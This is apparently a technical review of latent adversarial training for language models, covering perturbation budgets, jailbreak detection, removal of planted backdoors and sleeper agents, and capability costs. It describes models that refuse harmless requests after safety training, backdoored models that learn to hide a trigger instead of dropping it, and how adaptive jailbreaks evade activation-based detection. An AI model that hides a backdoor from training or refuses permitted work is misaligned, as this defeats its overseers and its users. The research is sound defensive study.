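| MNIST | Pixel | 95.5% | 15.5% |
| MNIST | On-manifold | 2.1% | 96.8% |
| MNIST | Both | 95.7% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Pixel | 50.2% | 8.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | On-manifold | 3.2% | 26.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Both | 49.8% | 28.5% |
| ImageNet subset | Pixel | 38.9% | 7.2% |
| ImageNet subset | On-manifold | 0.3% | 27.5% |
| ImageNet subset | Both | 37.9% | 20.5% |

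Training against either attack gave little robustness to the other. Training against both gave most of the benefit of each, and on the ImageNet subset it also raised accuracy on unattacked images to 78.0%, from 73.3% after training on pixel attacks alone. Lin and colleagues found that it also helped against attacks not used in training. With artificial fog, for example, accuracy was about 10 points higher than after pixel training.

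Xiao and colleagues offer a reason why pixel training leaves classifiers vulnerable in natural directions. They prove, for data drawn from a mixture of Gaussians, that adversarial training concentrates on off-manifold directions and neglects the others. They also attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier using only 500 of the 3,072 directions in pixel space. Accuracy fell to 12% with the 500 directions in which the images vary most, and to 22% with the 500 in which they vary least. These results support the idea behind whitening. However, a classifier trained only against changes in high-variance directions did worse than one trained against ordinary pixel changes.

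The comparison with language models is limited because an attacker who can only submit text can't choose activations directly. Anyone can send a classifier an image with arbitrary pixel values, so off-manifold images are reachable and dangerous. The image results therefore concern typical and atypical inputs that are all reachable, whereas LAT relies on training in unreachable states to protect reachable ones. The image results still make it risky to assume that robustness in one region extends to another. Some robustness does carry over in language models, at least for one attack, since the text attack had a 0% success rate on the LAT model.

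### The activations of real jailbreaks

If successful jailbreaks produced only typical activations, a plausibility constraint would not exclude them. Jailbreak-detection studies give some evidence on whether they do, although these studies tested the slightly different question of whether jailbreaks differ from harmless prompts. A difference would not show that jailbreak activations are atypical, since a classifier can easily separate recipes from legal contracts by their activations, and both are typical text.

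*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) compared internal activations for jailbreak and harmless prompts in several model families. In a Mamba model, which is not a transformer, the two kinds of prompt were separable in early layers and more so in deeper ones. In the transformers it examined, jailbreaks changed attention patterns in consistent, localised ways.

Attackers who try to avoid detection can remove much of this difference. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) reports that a simple distance between embeddings catches crude, handwritten jailbreaks almost perfectly. Against adaptive attacks, which the attacker adjusts to the defence, the activations at any single layer became effectively inseparable from those of harmless prompts. The path across layers still differed, because successful jailbreaks alternated between looking harmless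 and looking harmful, and the defence uses this pattern to detect them.

*TERM* (2026) also found that jailbreaks were spread over several regions rather than gathered in one, and that they overlapped with harmless prompts. It compared several families of jailbreak with four sets of harmless prompts at layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, during the first few tokens of each reply. The evidence comes from two-dimensional maps made with t-SNE, which keeps close neighbours together but can distort larger distances. The experimenters also scaled every vector to the same length before drawing the maps, so the maps could not show whether a jailbreak produced unusually long vectors.

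The overlap supports plausibility constraints, because an adversary confined to typical activations at one layer could still imitate many real attacks. The crude jailbreaks weaken that support, because a strict constraint might exclude activations that users can produce but that lie far from those of harmless prompts. A developer could check this by computing the whitened distance, or the correction made by a diffusion model like that of Luo and colleagues, for a large set of successful jailbreaks.

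The difference in paths matters for adversaries that attack several layers. When each layer has its own limit, as in the experiments of Sheshadri and colleagues, the adversary can create combinations of activations across layers that no text would produce. When an adversary alters only one layer, the later layers compute the rest of the path, but the adversary can't reproduce the back-and-forth pattern in the earlier layers.

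## Whether a small budget misses real failures

The commenter who raised the RSA-2048 objection to Jermyn's proposal worried that an adversary limited to small changes could not turn on a switch that needs a large change. Whether a small budget misses such a failure depends on which layer the adversary perturbs as well as on ε.

### A switch with a threshold

Suppose a model misbehaves whenever one activation in layer 20 exceeds 10. On ordinary text this activation is 0, but a trigger that the developers don't know about raises it to 50. An adversary at layer 20 with a budget of 6 can raise the activation only to 6, even if it changes nothing else. The model never misbehaves during the attack, so training doesn't remove the failure.

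Now move the adversary to layer 12, where the model computes a weaker version of the same signal, and suppose the layers in between amplify it fourfold. The adversary needs a push of just over 10/4 = 2.5. With a budget of 3, it can raise the activation at layer 20 to 12, and the model misbehaves. Half the budget finds a failure that the full budget missed eight layers later. In general, if the signal at layer $l$ grows by a factor $a_l$ on its way to a switch with threshold $\tau$, the adversary needs

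$$\varepsilon_l > \frac{\tau}{a_l}$$

Moving to an earlier layer doesn't always help, because the factor $a_l$ can be close to zero. A model that checks for the factors of RSA-2048 may have no simple signal to amplify before the comparison. This is the case the commenter worried about.

Attacking several layers at once also lowers the budget needed at each, since budgets of 3 at four layers can together change the activation by 12, even without amplification.

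The direction of a push matters far more than its length. In a layer of 4,096 activations, a random push would need a length of about 640 to move the switch by 10. An adversary that follows the gradient needs a much shorter push, but it moves toward whichever bad output is easiest to reach. If a push of 2 in an unrelated direction also produces a bad answer, PGD will probably find that one and miss the switch, even when its budget is large enough to reach it.

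Setting off the behaviour is also not enough to remove it. After an attack with a budget of 3 at layer 12, the model could pass the next round by raising its threshold from 10 to 13, or by amplifying the signal threefold instead of fourfold, which would limit the attack to 9. The real trigger would still work in both cases, because it raises the activation to 50, or to 37.5 with the weaker amplification. The adversary would need a budget of 50/4 = 12.5 to cover the value the real trigger produces. A smaller budget is enough if training cuts the connection between the switch and the bad behaviour, because the size of the signal then no longer matters. The example doesn't show which of these changes gradient descent would make.

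Readers of *Latent Adversarial Training* raised a similar problem in 2022. One asked why LAT would not push the model to encrypt its internal computations. Another suggested that the computations might only need to be slightly too hard for the Surgeon to identify. Training would then steer the model away from deceptive circuits that are easy to find, and a weaker Surgeon would leave more deceptive circuits in place. Jermyn agreed that this can happen. He thought developers could make the Surgeon about as powerful as they like, and the hard part is keeping it weak enough for a well-behaved model to withstand.

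### Planted backdoors with unlisted responses

Researchers can test whether a small budget misses real failures by planting backdoors in a model. Casper and colleagues did this by corrupting training data. In their image classifier, four triggers were patches of 64 by 64 pixels and four were natural features that some photographs already contained. They paired each trigger with a randomly chosen wrong label. Their text classifier detected descriptions of people being injured, and each of its backdoors was a mislabelled sentence that appeared 250 times in the training data. In Llama-2-7B-chat, each backdoor linked a keyword to a nonsensical sentence, with 25 poisoned examples per keyword.

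The table gives their test-by-test comparison of LAT with input-level training, which perturbs pixels for images and embeddings for text. The percentages refer to the area under the Pareto frontier, so 68% means LAT improved this area by 68% more than input-level training did.

| Model | Test | LAT compared with input-level training |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | 18 unseen kinds of attack | 68% greater improvement |
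| Image classifier | Patch backdoors | 68% greater improvement |
| Image classifier | Natural-feature backdoors | 1.5% greater improvement |
| Text classifier | Attacks written by people | 1.1% greater improvement |
| Text classifier | Backdoors | 1.0% greater improvement |
| Llama-2, Anthropic-HH data | Backdoors | LAT better |
| Llama-2, BeaverTails data | Backdoors | Input-level training better |

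On images, LAT produced every model on the frontiers. Random changes of the same length did worse, as the threshold example suggests, because they have almost no chance of pointing at a switch. In the text classifier, LAT did best mainly where accuracy and robustness were most evenly balanced, and other methods produced some of the models on the frontier.

On BeaverTails, a collection of prompts with harmful and harmless replies, LAT did worse than input-level training at removing planted backdoors but better at making the model forget harmful text. The backdoors were the same as in the Anthropic-HH run, so the difference between the runs came from the rest of the training data. LAT may have done worse on the backdoors because its adversary was untargeted. The adversary only had to make the good reply unlikely, and reproducing a memorised nonsensical sentence is a roundabout way of doing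 that. A larger budget might not have helped.

Casper and colleagues varied ε in all these experiments but pooled the models from every budget into the same frontiers. The results therefore show how well LAT can do at some budget in the range, but not whether small budgets missed backdoors that larger ones removed or whether the loss on BeaverTails came from a poor choice of budget.

### Backdoors with a roughly known response

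Sheshadri and colleagues gave their adversary a target. They used five models from a backdoor-finding competition, whose organisers had trained each model to comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained a secret keyword. The researchers treated the keyword as unknown but assumed a developer would know roughly what the bad behaviour looked like. They represented that behaviour with a separate dataset of harmful replies, not samples from the triggered model.

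The baseline was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one reply over another. Write $h$ for the unaltered activations, $y$ for the harmless reply, $\tilde{y}$ for the harmful one, and $P_{\text{ref}}$ for the probabilities that a frozen reference copy of the model gives. The adversary minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{P_\theta(\tilde{y}\mid h+\delta)}{P_{\text{ref}}(\tilde{y}\mid h)} - \log\frac{P_\theta(y\mid h+\delta)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y\mid h)}\right]\right)$$

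where $\sigma$ squeezes its argument into the range from 0 to 1 and $\beta$ sets how sharply it does so. The loss falls as the perturbation makes the harmful reply more likely, relative to the reference, than the harmless one. The model then trains on the same loss with the two replies swapped and the perturbation in place. The adversary attacked four layers, and training ran for 1,024 steps.

A separate model scored the replies, giving safer ones higher scores. The table gives the average score on prompts that contained the trigger. For the last two columns, training also used a competition team's approximate reconstructions of the triggers.

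| Model | Before | DPO | DPO with LAT | DPO, guessed triggers | DPO with LAT, guessed triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −12.1 | −12.7 | 1.6 | −12.7 | 2.4 |
| 2 | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | −4.2 | 3.8 |
| 3 | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| 4 | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | −4.0 | 0.7 |
| 5 | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | −4.4 | 3.0 |
| Average | −9.3 | −6.3 | 1.9 | −5.0 | 2.6 |

LAT with no information about the trigger did far better than DPO with an approximate trigger. This is strong evidence that perturbing activations can reach a failure that ordinary training misses. LAT also caused little loss of general ability in most runs.

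However, LAT did not remove the backdoors entirely. The models trained with LAT scored 3.9 on average without the trigger, and adding it still lowered their score by about 2 points, compared with a drop of 11.5 before LAT. Model 4 had the largest remaining gap, scoring 3.9 without the trigger and 0.0 with it. In terms of the threshold example, its trigger may produce a state partly outside the region the adversary covered. The reported scores aren't enough to confirm this, because Sheshadri and colleagues chose the bound by a sweep and report scores only for the bound they chose. That budget worked on these five models, but how much smaller it could have been is unknown.

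Their paper suggests that LAT solves the problem of sleeper agents, models that behave well until they see a sign that they are in use, but the experiment supports a narrower claim. The adversary needed examples of the kind of harm the backdoor caused. Here that was compliance with harmful requests, which public datasets cover well. A developer who suspects a hidden behaviour but can't guess what it is has no examples to use as the adversary's target $\tilde{y}$. The experiment also didn't compare LAT with an embedding-space adversary or random changes, so the gain may not depend on attacking the hidden layers specifically.

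### When training entrenches a backdoor

Training can also make a backdoor stronger. Casper and colleagues tracked Llama-2's loss on the planted nonsensical sentences, which rises as the model forgets them. For some settings and stopping points, the loss fell below its starting value, although the training data contained no triggers. This happened with LAT, with the embedding-space adversary and with random changes, so a badly aimed adversary can't be the only cause. In the table above, DPO alone also strengthened Model 1's backdoor, lowering its score from −12.1 to −12.7, while LAT raised the score to 1.6.

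Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* reported a related effect in 2024. An automated search found inputs that made a backdoored model misbehave, and training penalised the misbehaviour. The model became better at recognising its real trigger, which hid the unsafe behaviour instead of removing it. The model in the threshold example does the same when it raises its threshold from 10 to 13, because near misses stop working but the real trigger still works.

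If LAT can entrench a failure, a small budget might be worse than no adversary, because it would train the model to ignore weak versions of the signal. The developer's later searches would then find nothing. Neither Casper and colleagues nor Sheshadri and colleagues report entrenchment separately for each budget, so this is a guess.

Backdoors also differ a lot in how easily ordinary training removes them. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a 2026 attempt to replicate the Anthropic result, planted a simple backdoor in Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B that made them repeat a hostile phrase whenever a marker of deployment came before the user's message. The experimenters made five backdoored models, varying the optimiser and whether the harmless training replies came from a model that had first reasoned in a scratchpad. They tried to remove the backdoor by training on ordinary helpful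 replies, or on replies written in the style of a pirate.

Pirate training completely or mostly removed the backdoor from four of the five models, while training on ordinary helpful replies mostly removed it from one. Neither method worked on an 8B model trained on replies without a scratchpad, although the experimenters had expected such a model to be less robust because of the results in *Sleeper Agents*. On the 70B models, pirate training took fewer than 32 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003 and more than ten times as many at 0.0001.

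This complicates every result in which LAT removes a backdoor, because almost any training would remove a fragile backdoor. The comparisons with DPO and with random changes partly guard against this problem. For example, DPO left the backdoors of models 1 and 4 almost untouched, so at least those backdoors were hard to remove by ordinary means.

A backdoor that seems gone may come back. When the experimenters trained the pirate models to speak normally, the hostile phrase returned, which suggests that pirate training had suppressed the backdoor without removing it. In several runs with ordinary replies, the backdoor faded and then reappeared during the same training, and the experimenters could not predict when this would happen.

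Sheshadri and colleagues tested whether the effects of LAT last in unlearning, but they did not run this test on backdoors. They used RMU to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Zephyr-7B. RMU alone lowered the model's score on a multiple-choice test from 62.5% to 31.9%, and RMU with LAT lowered it to 25.0%, the score expected from random guessing. They then trained each model repeatedly on two examples from the removed material, and the scores rose to 50.3% without LAT and 43.0% with it. Across all the methods and subjects they tested, this retraining closed 74.7% of the gap to the original model when LAT was not used and 59.9% when it was. LAT made the knowledge harder to recover, but a score equal to guessing did not mean that the knowledge was gone. Similarly, if a sweep stops at the first budget with a perfect score, the model could still have failures that the score doesn't reveal.

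### Experiments that report results by budget

Merzouk and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on personality statements and measured how the success of harmful requests changed with the budget ε. Success fell as ε rose, but much more slowly beyond ε = 1. They argue that the exact value is unimportant because their usual budget of 6 is well past the point where the curve flattens.

The low end of this curve is evidence that small budgets miss real failures. A model trained with a budget below 1 still gave harmful replies that a model trained at 1 would refuse.

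The flat part of the curve is harder to interpret. In their main results, attack success was close to zero after 30 training steps, so a stronger adversary could hardly lower it further. The search may also not have used the larger budgets. With 16 steps of length 0.1, for example, a perturbation can reach a length of at most 1.6, so budgets of 2 and 6 would give identical attacks. The tests were also all direct requests or known jailbreaks. A hidden switch that takes a perturbation of length 5 to trigger would not affect any of these scores, so the curve would flatten at 1 whether or not the model had such a switch.

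The curve may look different for other models too. Mistral-7B started with much less safety training. After training with the same budget, 33% of direct harmful requests still succeeded, and two jailbreak methods that rephrase requests in natural language succeeded 25% and 17% of the time. Merzouk and colleagues suggest that more training might lower these rates. A larger budget might also help, but they did not vary ε on Mistral.

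They also attacked one layer at a time. Attacks on layers 8 to 16, in the middle of the network, produced the largest reductions, while attacks on the embeddings or the last layers were much less effective. They attribute this to the middle layers having processed the text beyond its surface features but not yet determined the output. In the threshold example, the signal would already exist in the middle layers, and the network could still amplify it.

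If Merzouk and colleagues kept ε at 6 for every layer, a small budget can't explain the weak result at the embeddings, because 6 is probably a very large change there. A larger budget might have done better in the last layers, where activations have larger norms. Training against attacks on the embeddings and four layers together took fewer steps to reach any given level of robustness than training against attacks on any single layer.

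The best layer in Casper and colleagues' text classifier was earlier, but they used a different task and type of model, so the disagreement is mild. Both results are evidence against relying on an embedding-space adversary alone.

Image classifiers provide the clearest evidence on backdoors. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) searches for alternative triggers, which are pixel changes that set off a planted backdoor without containing its original trigger. It tests budgets of 8, 16 and 32 steps out of 255 per pixel on three image datasets. Triggers found with larger budgets generally set off the backdoor more often, though a budget of 8 was enough in many cases.

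The exception was a kind of backdoor whose trigger differs from image to image. The search did worst on these backdoors at the smallest budget but reached high success rates at larger ones. A developer who had tested only at a budget of 8 could have concluded that such a model was nearly clean. This result comes from attacks on finished models, and a real input can produce any pixel change, so it offers little guidance on how to train against states that no text produces. But it confirms that the budget needed to expose a backdoor depends on how the backdoor works, which a developer looking for an unknown backdoor doesn't know in advance.

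### Estimating the size of an unknown backdoor

The experiments in *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* (2026) did not include LAT. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) removes a backdoor from a language model by editing its weights rather than using LAT. It assumes that the defender already knows the trigger, so it does not address how far to search.

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes a defence against backdoors whose triggers are unknown. It reports that different backdoors for the same task can change a model's activations in very similar ways, even when their triggers have nothing in common. The defender plants a second backdoor with a chosen trigger, then trains the model to behave well when that trigger is present. Because the two backdoors share an internal mechanism, removing the planted one also weakens the unknown one.

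The same finding suggests a way to choose ε for LAT. A developer could plant a dummy backdoor with trigger $t$ in a copy of the model and measure how far the trigger moves the activations at some layer:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{dummy}} = \operatorname{average}_x \,\big\| f(x \text{ with } t) - f(x) \big\|$$

The comparison must use token positions that both versions of the prompt share, such as the last token of the request, because the trigger adds tokens. If the dummy trigger moves the activations by 15 on average, a budget of 6 at that layer is probably too small to imitate it, although amplification could let a smaller perturbation set off the behaviour. The developer could then run LAT at several budgets without the dummy trigger, and check which budget removes the dummy backdoor and whether the backdoor returns after further training.

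This method's weak point is its assumption that backdoors are similar to one another. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* found this similarity among deliberately planted backdoors within the same task. A model that had learned by itself to misbehave outside training might store the behaviour differently, and the distance measured for a planted backdoor could then be far too small.

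## What a larger budget costs in capability

A developer who can't tell how far an unknown trigger moves the activations has a reason to choose a large budget. The main reason not to is that training under a strong adversary can make the model refuse harmless requests and do worse at ordinary tasks.

### When the demands conflict

LAT trains the model to refuse at every state within ε of a harmful request's state. But the model also has to answer harmless requests, and some of their states are close to those of harmful requests. Suppose one user asks how to kill a frozen process on a computer, another asks how to kill a person, and the states of the two questions are, say, 10 apart. If the budget ε is below 10, the model can refuse at every state within ε of the harmful question and still answer the computer question. At 10, the computer question's state is included, so training requires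 the model to both refuse and answer at the same state.

Some methods perturb the harmless requests too, so that the model stays helpful under attack. Each question then has its own ball, and the two balls meet once the budget reaches 5. For two requests a distance $D$ apart, the demands conflict when

$$\varepsilon \ge D \;\text{ (only the harmful request perturbed)} \quad\text{or}\quad \varepsilon \ge D/2 \;\text{ (both perturbed)}$$

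After that, no setting of the weights meets both demands. The model may refuse the computer question, or it may represent the two questions less distinctly, even though other tasks depend on the difference.

A larger budget starts to reduce capability before the balls touch. Suppose the refusal must lead by 4 logits everywhere in the harmful request's ball, and the answer must lead by 4 logits at the computer question. The lead must then change by 8 over the remaining distance of $10 - \varepsilon$, which is 0.8 per unit of distance with no adversary, 2 at a budget of 6, and 8 at a budget of 9. When the lead changes this sharply, the model may refuse a harmless question because the user worded it slightly differently.

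The adversary doesn't search at random, so it may reach harmless states even though a ball in thousands of dimensions would almost never contain a particular one by chance. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of LAT methods that add a difference-of-means vector, pointing from harmful prompts to harmless ones, to the activations of a harmful request. The shift makes the request resemble a harmless one, and the model complies. A gradient search for compliance probably often moves in a similar direction, in which case training teaches the model to refuse in the states that most resemble harmless requests.

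The ball picture is too pessimistic when the adversary has to share its perturbations across prompts. Chen and colleagues perturb both harmless and harmful prompts, but they draw all the perturbations from one set of 64 vectors. Adding the same vector to both questions in the example leaves them 10 apart. Adding different vectors can bring them closer, but if the vectors are perpendicular and have length $\lambda$, they close a gap of at most $\lambda\sqrt{2}$, so the questions could not meet until $\lambda$ reached about 7.1.

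### What happens as the adversary gets stronger

Xhonneux and colleagues trained seven versions of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, with budgets from 0.00125 to 0.3 of the average embedding length. They plotted each version's MMLU score against the loss of a GCG attack on it, which is higher when the attack has more difficulty drawing out the harmful reply. The results ranged from highly robust models with no utility to models that scored slightly higher than the original on MMLU but were less robust than it.

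The seven models also differed in a second setting, β, so the budget doesn't explain every difference between them. β belongs to the training method, a preference loss called CAPO. Let $r$ be how much training has raised the log-probability of the safe reply under attack, compared with the original model, minus the same quantity for the harmful reply. CAPO minimizes

$$\left(r - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

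With β at 0.25, the target for $r$ is 2, so the odds of the safe reply against the harmful one should improve by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4. A smaller β sets a more extreme target. In the plot for β, MMLU fell as low as 0.25, the score expected from guessing on four-option questions. In the plot for ε, it fell to 0, so that model was no longer giving usable answers.

Xhonneux and colleagues associate larger budgets with more robustness and less utility in their main text, but in their appendix MMLU rises from 0 to about 0.39 as ε grows from 0.0125 to 0.1. The main text is probably right. When they trained Gemma with the same loss and no attack, MMLU changed by only 0.1 points, so a tiny budget should not have reduced it to 0.

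Chen and colleagues' sweep is easier to interpret, because each of their perturbations has exactly the length $\lambda$, whereas a PGD perturbation may stop well short of its budget. On Qwen2.5-7B, raising $\lambda$ from 5 to 15 made the adversary more effective and the trained model more robust. Beyond 15, the perturbed model's replies grew more varied but less harmful, and the model trained against these perturbations became slightly less robust. It also refused harmless requests clearly more often and won less often on AlpacaEval, where a judge compares its replies with another model's.

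Chen and colleagues attribute the extra refusals to activations pushed outside the normal range. Overlapping demands would also produce them, and the sweep can't separate the two explanations. For their Llama and Mistral models they used a strength of 1.5, a tenth of the Qwen value, so a budget that suits one model may be far too large for another.

Their comparison with earlier methods is less reliable. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that sound harmful, they report that targeted LAT raised the refusal rate from 9.97% to 38.44% on Llama-3-8B, from 5.58% to 21.51% on Qwen, and from 1.21% to 4.67% on Mistral. Each reported increase is by a factor of about 3.86. For each of the other three existing methods, the factor is also nearly the same on all three models, at about 3.00, 3.24 and 2.75. Independent measurements would almost never agree so closely, so at least some of these rates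 were probably not measured independently, and they are weak evidence of how much LAT increases refusals.

The adversary doesn't cause all of a model's capability loss. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Phi-3-mini with the preference loss, its MMLU score fell by 4.1 points without the attack and by 2.2 points with it. A developer measuring the budget's effect on capability therefore has to include a budget of zero in the sweep.

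### The price of defending against jailbreaks

Sheshadri and colleagues ran that comparison on Llama-3-8B. Their refusal training uses the "toward" and "away" terms without an adversary, and their full method adds an adversary at the embeddings and four later layers. MT-Bench tests open-ended conversation. In a PAIR attack, a second language model keeps rewriting a prompt until it works. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply. Many-shot attacks fill the prompt with examples of compliance.

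| Measure | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.638 | 0.639 | 0.613 |
| MT-Bench | 0.839 | 0.836 | 0.829 |
| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Direct requests succeeding | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR succeeding | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling succeeding | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt succeeding | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0% |
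| GCG succeeding | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG succeeding | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |

Compared with the original model, the full method lowers MMLU by 2.5 points and cuts the success rate of prefilling attacks from 48.8% to 6.8%, but refusal training alone had already achieved most of the gain without lowering MMLU. Adding the adversaries lowered MMLU by 2.6 points and, except for PAIR, reduced each attack's success rate by only a few more points. Small success rates are also uncertain because the automatic grader sometimes counts failed attacks as successes. Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that these false positives are the majority in some cases.

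Untargeted LAT, which uses a weaker adversary, harmed general performance less than targeted LAT did. However, it left the model much more vulnerable to prefilling and GCG attacks.

On Llama-2-7B, LAT didn't increase refusals of harmless requests beyond what refusal training had already caused. The original model answered 97.6% of them, the model with refusal training 93.6%, and the model trained against both adversaries 96.2%, but its MT-Bench score fell from 0.633 to 0.586.

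### Unlearning and backdoor removal

In unlearning, LAT's effect on capability depended on the method it was added to. With RMU, which scrambles the activations for an unwanted subject, LAT lowered MMLU by another 1.2 points and AGIEval, a test built from exam questions, by another 2.1. With gradient ascent, which trains the model to do badly on the unwanted text, LAT raised the AGIEval score from 0.302 to 0.321 and also improved unlearning, lowering the score on hazardous biology from 37.4% to 26.9%, close to guessing. Gradient ascent alone had already reduced the AGIEval score from 0.395 to 0.302, which may have left LAT more room to help.

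A small average drop may hide larger drops in a few subjects. MMLU covers 57 subjects, and if they count equally, the average would fall 1.2 points if four of them lost 17 points each and the rest lost nothing. That could happen when a model is trained to unlearn dangerous biology, since the activations for ordinary biology questions presumably lie near the ones it is learning to scramble. Sheshadri and colleagues report only the overall MMLU score.

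Backdoor removal reduced capability less. Adding LAT to DPO lowered the MMLU score by a point or less in nine of the ten comparisons. In the tenth, on a model trained with guessed triggers, the score fell from 0.464 to 0.441.

### Losses that protect ordinary ability

The usual countermeasure is a second loss on harmless data:

$$L_{\text{model}} = L_{\text{defense}} + L_{\text{benign}}$$

The first term trains the model to behave well under attack. Sheshadri and colleagues always compute the second term on unperturbed harmless prompts. In the two-question example, the conflict therefore starts at a budget of 10 instead of 5.

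They tried two versions of the second loss. One is ordinary training on harmless prompts with good replies, which they used for Llama-2. The other, which they used for Llama-3, is a KL penalty. It compares the probabilities that the original model and the trained model give to each possible next token $k$:

$$\text{KL} = \sum_k P_{\text{original}}(k)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{original}}(k)}{P_\theta(k)}$$

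Suppose the original model starts its reply to a harmless question with an answer 90% of the time and a refusal 10% of the time. If training moves this to 50% each, the penalty is 0.37. If it moves it to 89% and 11%, the penalty is about 0.0005. Ordinary training pulls the model towards the dataset's replies, which may be worse than its own, while the penalty only discourages it from moving away from its original behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the penalty generally worked better, and suggest that its advantage matters most for models more capable than the source of the data.

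Xhonneux and colleagues' other method, CAT, trains on seven harmless examples for every harmful one. They still found that the "away" term tended to take over, and the models in which it did usually stopped answering harmless requests. The term is the log-probability of the harmful reply, which has no lower limit, so training can always gain by pushing it down further. They added a cut-off $c$ to each term. If $L'$ is the original loss, the new loss is

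$$L = \begin{cases} L' & \text{if } L' \ge c \\ 0.999\,c + 0.001\,L' & \text{if } L' < c \end{cases}$$

Below the cut-off, further progress is weighted a thousandth as much. They set the cut-off $c$ to −5, the natural logarithm of about 0.7%, for the "away" term on most models. Later work has changed the cut-offs in opposite directions. Fu and Wang made them less strict to preserve utility, whereas Hu and colleagues removed them because that improved robustness.

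CAPO needs no harmless data. Its loss has a target, so training stops pushing once the safe reply has gained enough, and its comparison with the original model discourages large changes. On Phi-3-mini, the CAPO-trained model answered 90% of a set of harmless requests, compared with 65% after CAT and 97.5% for the original model. MMLU was almost the same after both methods, at 67.2 and 67.3.

The training data can also include harmless requests that sound harmful. In the overlap picture, these examples fall where the demands compete. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) uses 200 such prompts from XSTest, a test of exaggerated caution, alongside 4,500 ordinary instructions and 5,000 harmful prompts. The original model writes all the replies, so training doesn't also teach another model's style.

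If a harmless state does lie inside the ball, these losses can only determine which demand takes priority. Hu and colleagues showed this in practice with ε set to infinity. They varied the weight of the KL penalty and the number of attack steps, and each combination gave a different balance between resisting jailbreaks and answering XSTest prompts. Those two settings controlled the balance, as a budget usually does.

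Using more varied harmful prompts seems to reduce capability less than using a stronger adversary. When Hu and colleagues raised the number of generated prompts for each harmful behaviour from 1 to 16, the success rate of their strongest attack on Llama-3-8B fell from 54% to 22%, while the share of XSTest prompts that the model answered stayed at around 40%. The original model answered 66%, so their method still made the model answer fewer of these prompts.

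### Tests that hide the cost

A chat model is designed to take input in a chat template, which marks which text comes from the user and which from the model. Standard runs of MMLU and of ARC, a set of school science questions, omit the template, while safety tests include it. As Xhonneux and colleagues point out, a developer can then measure robustness with the template and utility without it. ARC also scores a model by the probabilities it gives to the listed answers, so a model that would refuse the question in conversation can still get full marks.

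Xhonneux and colleagues' clearest example is a version of Zephyr-7B that other researchers had trained with R2D2. It scored 61.7 on MMLU, compared with 60.3 for ordinary Zephyr. Xhonneux and colleagues then wrote 40 harmless requests in the style of the harmful training data, such as "Tell me a story", and sent them with the chat template. Ordinary Zephyr answered all of them, but the R2D2 model answered 42.5%.

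The R2D2 model did answer when the user asked politely whether it could tell a story, but it also answered some harmful requests phrased the same way. It had apparently learned to refuse commands in a certain grammatical style, because the harmful examples in its training shared that style. A conversation test with differently worded questions could miss this.

The chat template alone revealed less. When Xhonneux and colleagues used it to ask 5,700 MMLU questions, the R2D2 model refused 308 (5%) and their own version of Zephyr refused 217 (4%), while ordinary Zephyr refused none. Even these rates are a bad sign for exam questions, but a developer who saw only them would greatly underestimate how often the R2D2 model refused simple commands.

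The same 40 requests exposed a problem in a method that doesn't change the budget. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to the training examples on which the attack does best. An example with loss $L_i$ gets a weight proportional to $e^{L_i/\tau}$, so a smaller $\tau$ makes the weights more uneven. For two examples with losses of 1 and 3, the harder one gets 55% of the weight if $\tau$ is 10 and 88% if $\tau$ is 1.

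On Llama-3-8B, one version of this method had an average attack success rate of 0%, compared with 6.25% for CAT. MMLU fell by only 0.6 points, but the share of harmless requests that the model answered fell from 100% to 65%. A second version, which recalculates the weighting at every step, kept that share at 100% and had an attack success rate of 4.5%. The perturbation budget was the same in every case, so varying ε alone doesn't control how much capability the model loses.

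Zhang and colleagues' results are also noisy. They tested two copies of Llama-3-8B trained with CAT, one released by CAT's developers and one they trained themselves from the public code. The first answered 85% of the harmless requests and the second 100%. With only 40 requests, a difference of five or ten points between two budgets means little on this test. CAPO's preference loss did not reliably keep models answering harmless requests either. On Zephyr, adding Zhang and colleagues' weighting to CAPO cut the share answered from 97.5% to 55% in one version and 47.5% in the other.

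### How severe the loss is

*Latent Personality Alignment* (Le, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) studies the same kind of training on personality statements as Merzouk and colleagues, with LAT as a baseline. It reports that LAT "can severely degrade utility". On Llama-3-8B, LAT lowered MMLU from 0.630 to 0.613, which agrees with the original LAT paper, but it lowered the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 0.754 to 0.458.

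A likely reason for the difference is that the model chooses among given options on MMLU, while on GSM8K it has to write out several correct steps in a row. Training could damage the second ability and barely affect the first. The model might also refuse some of the GSM8K problems. Le and colleagues don't report which happened.

The table shows test results for Llama-3-8B before and after LAT. Hu and colleagues tested the model that Sheshadri and colleagues had released, so the third and fourth rows reflect the same training.

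| Test | Before | After LAT | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.638 | 0.613 | Sheshadri and colleagues |
| MT-Bench | 0.839 | 0.829 | Sheshadri and colleagues |
| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 99.8% | Sheshadri and colleagues |
| XSTest prompts answered | 66.0% | 44.4% | Hu and colleagues |
| GSM8K | 0.754 | 0.458 | Le and colleagues |

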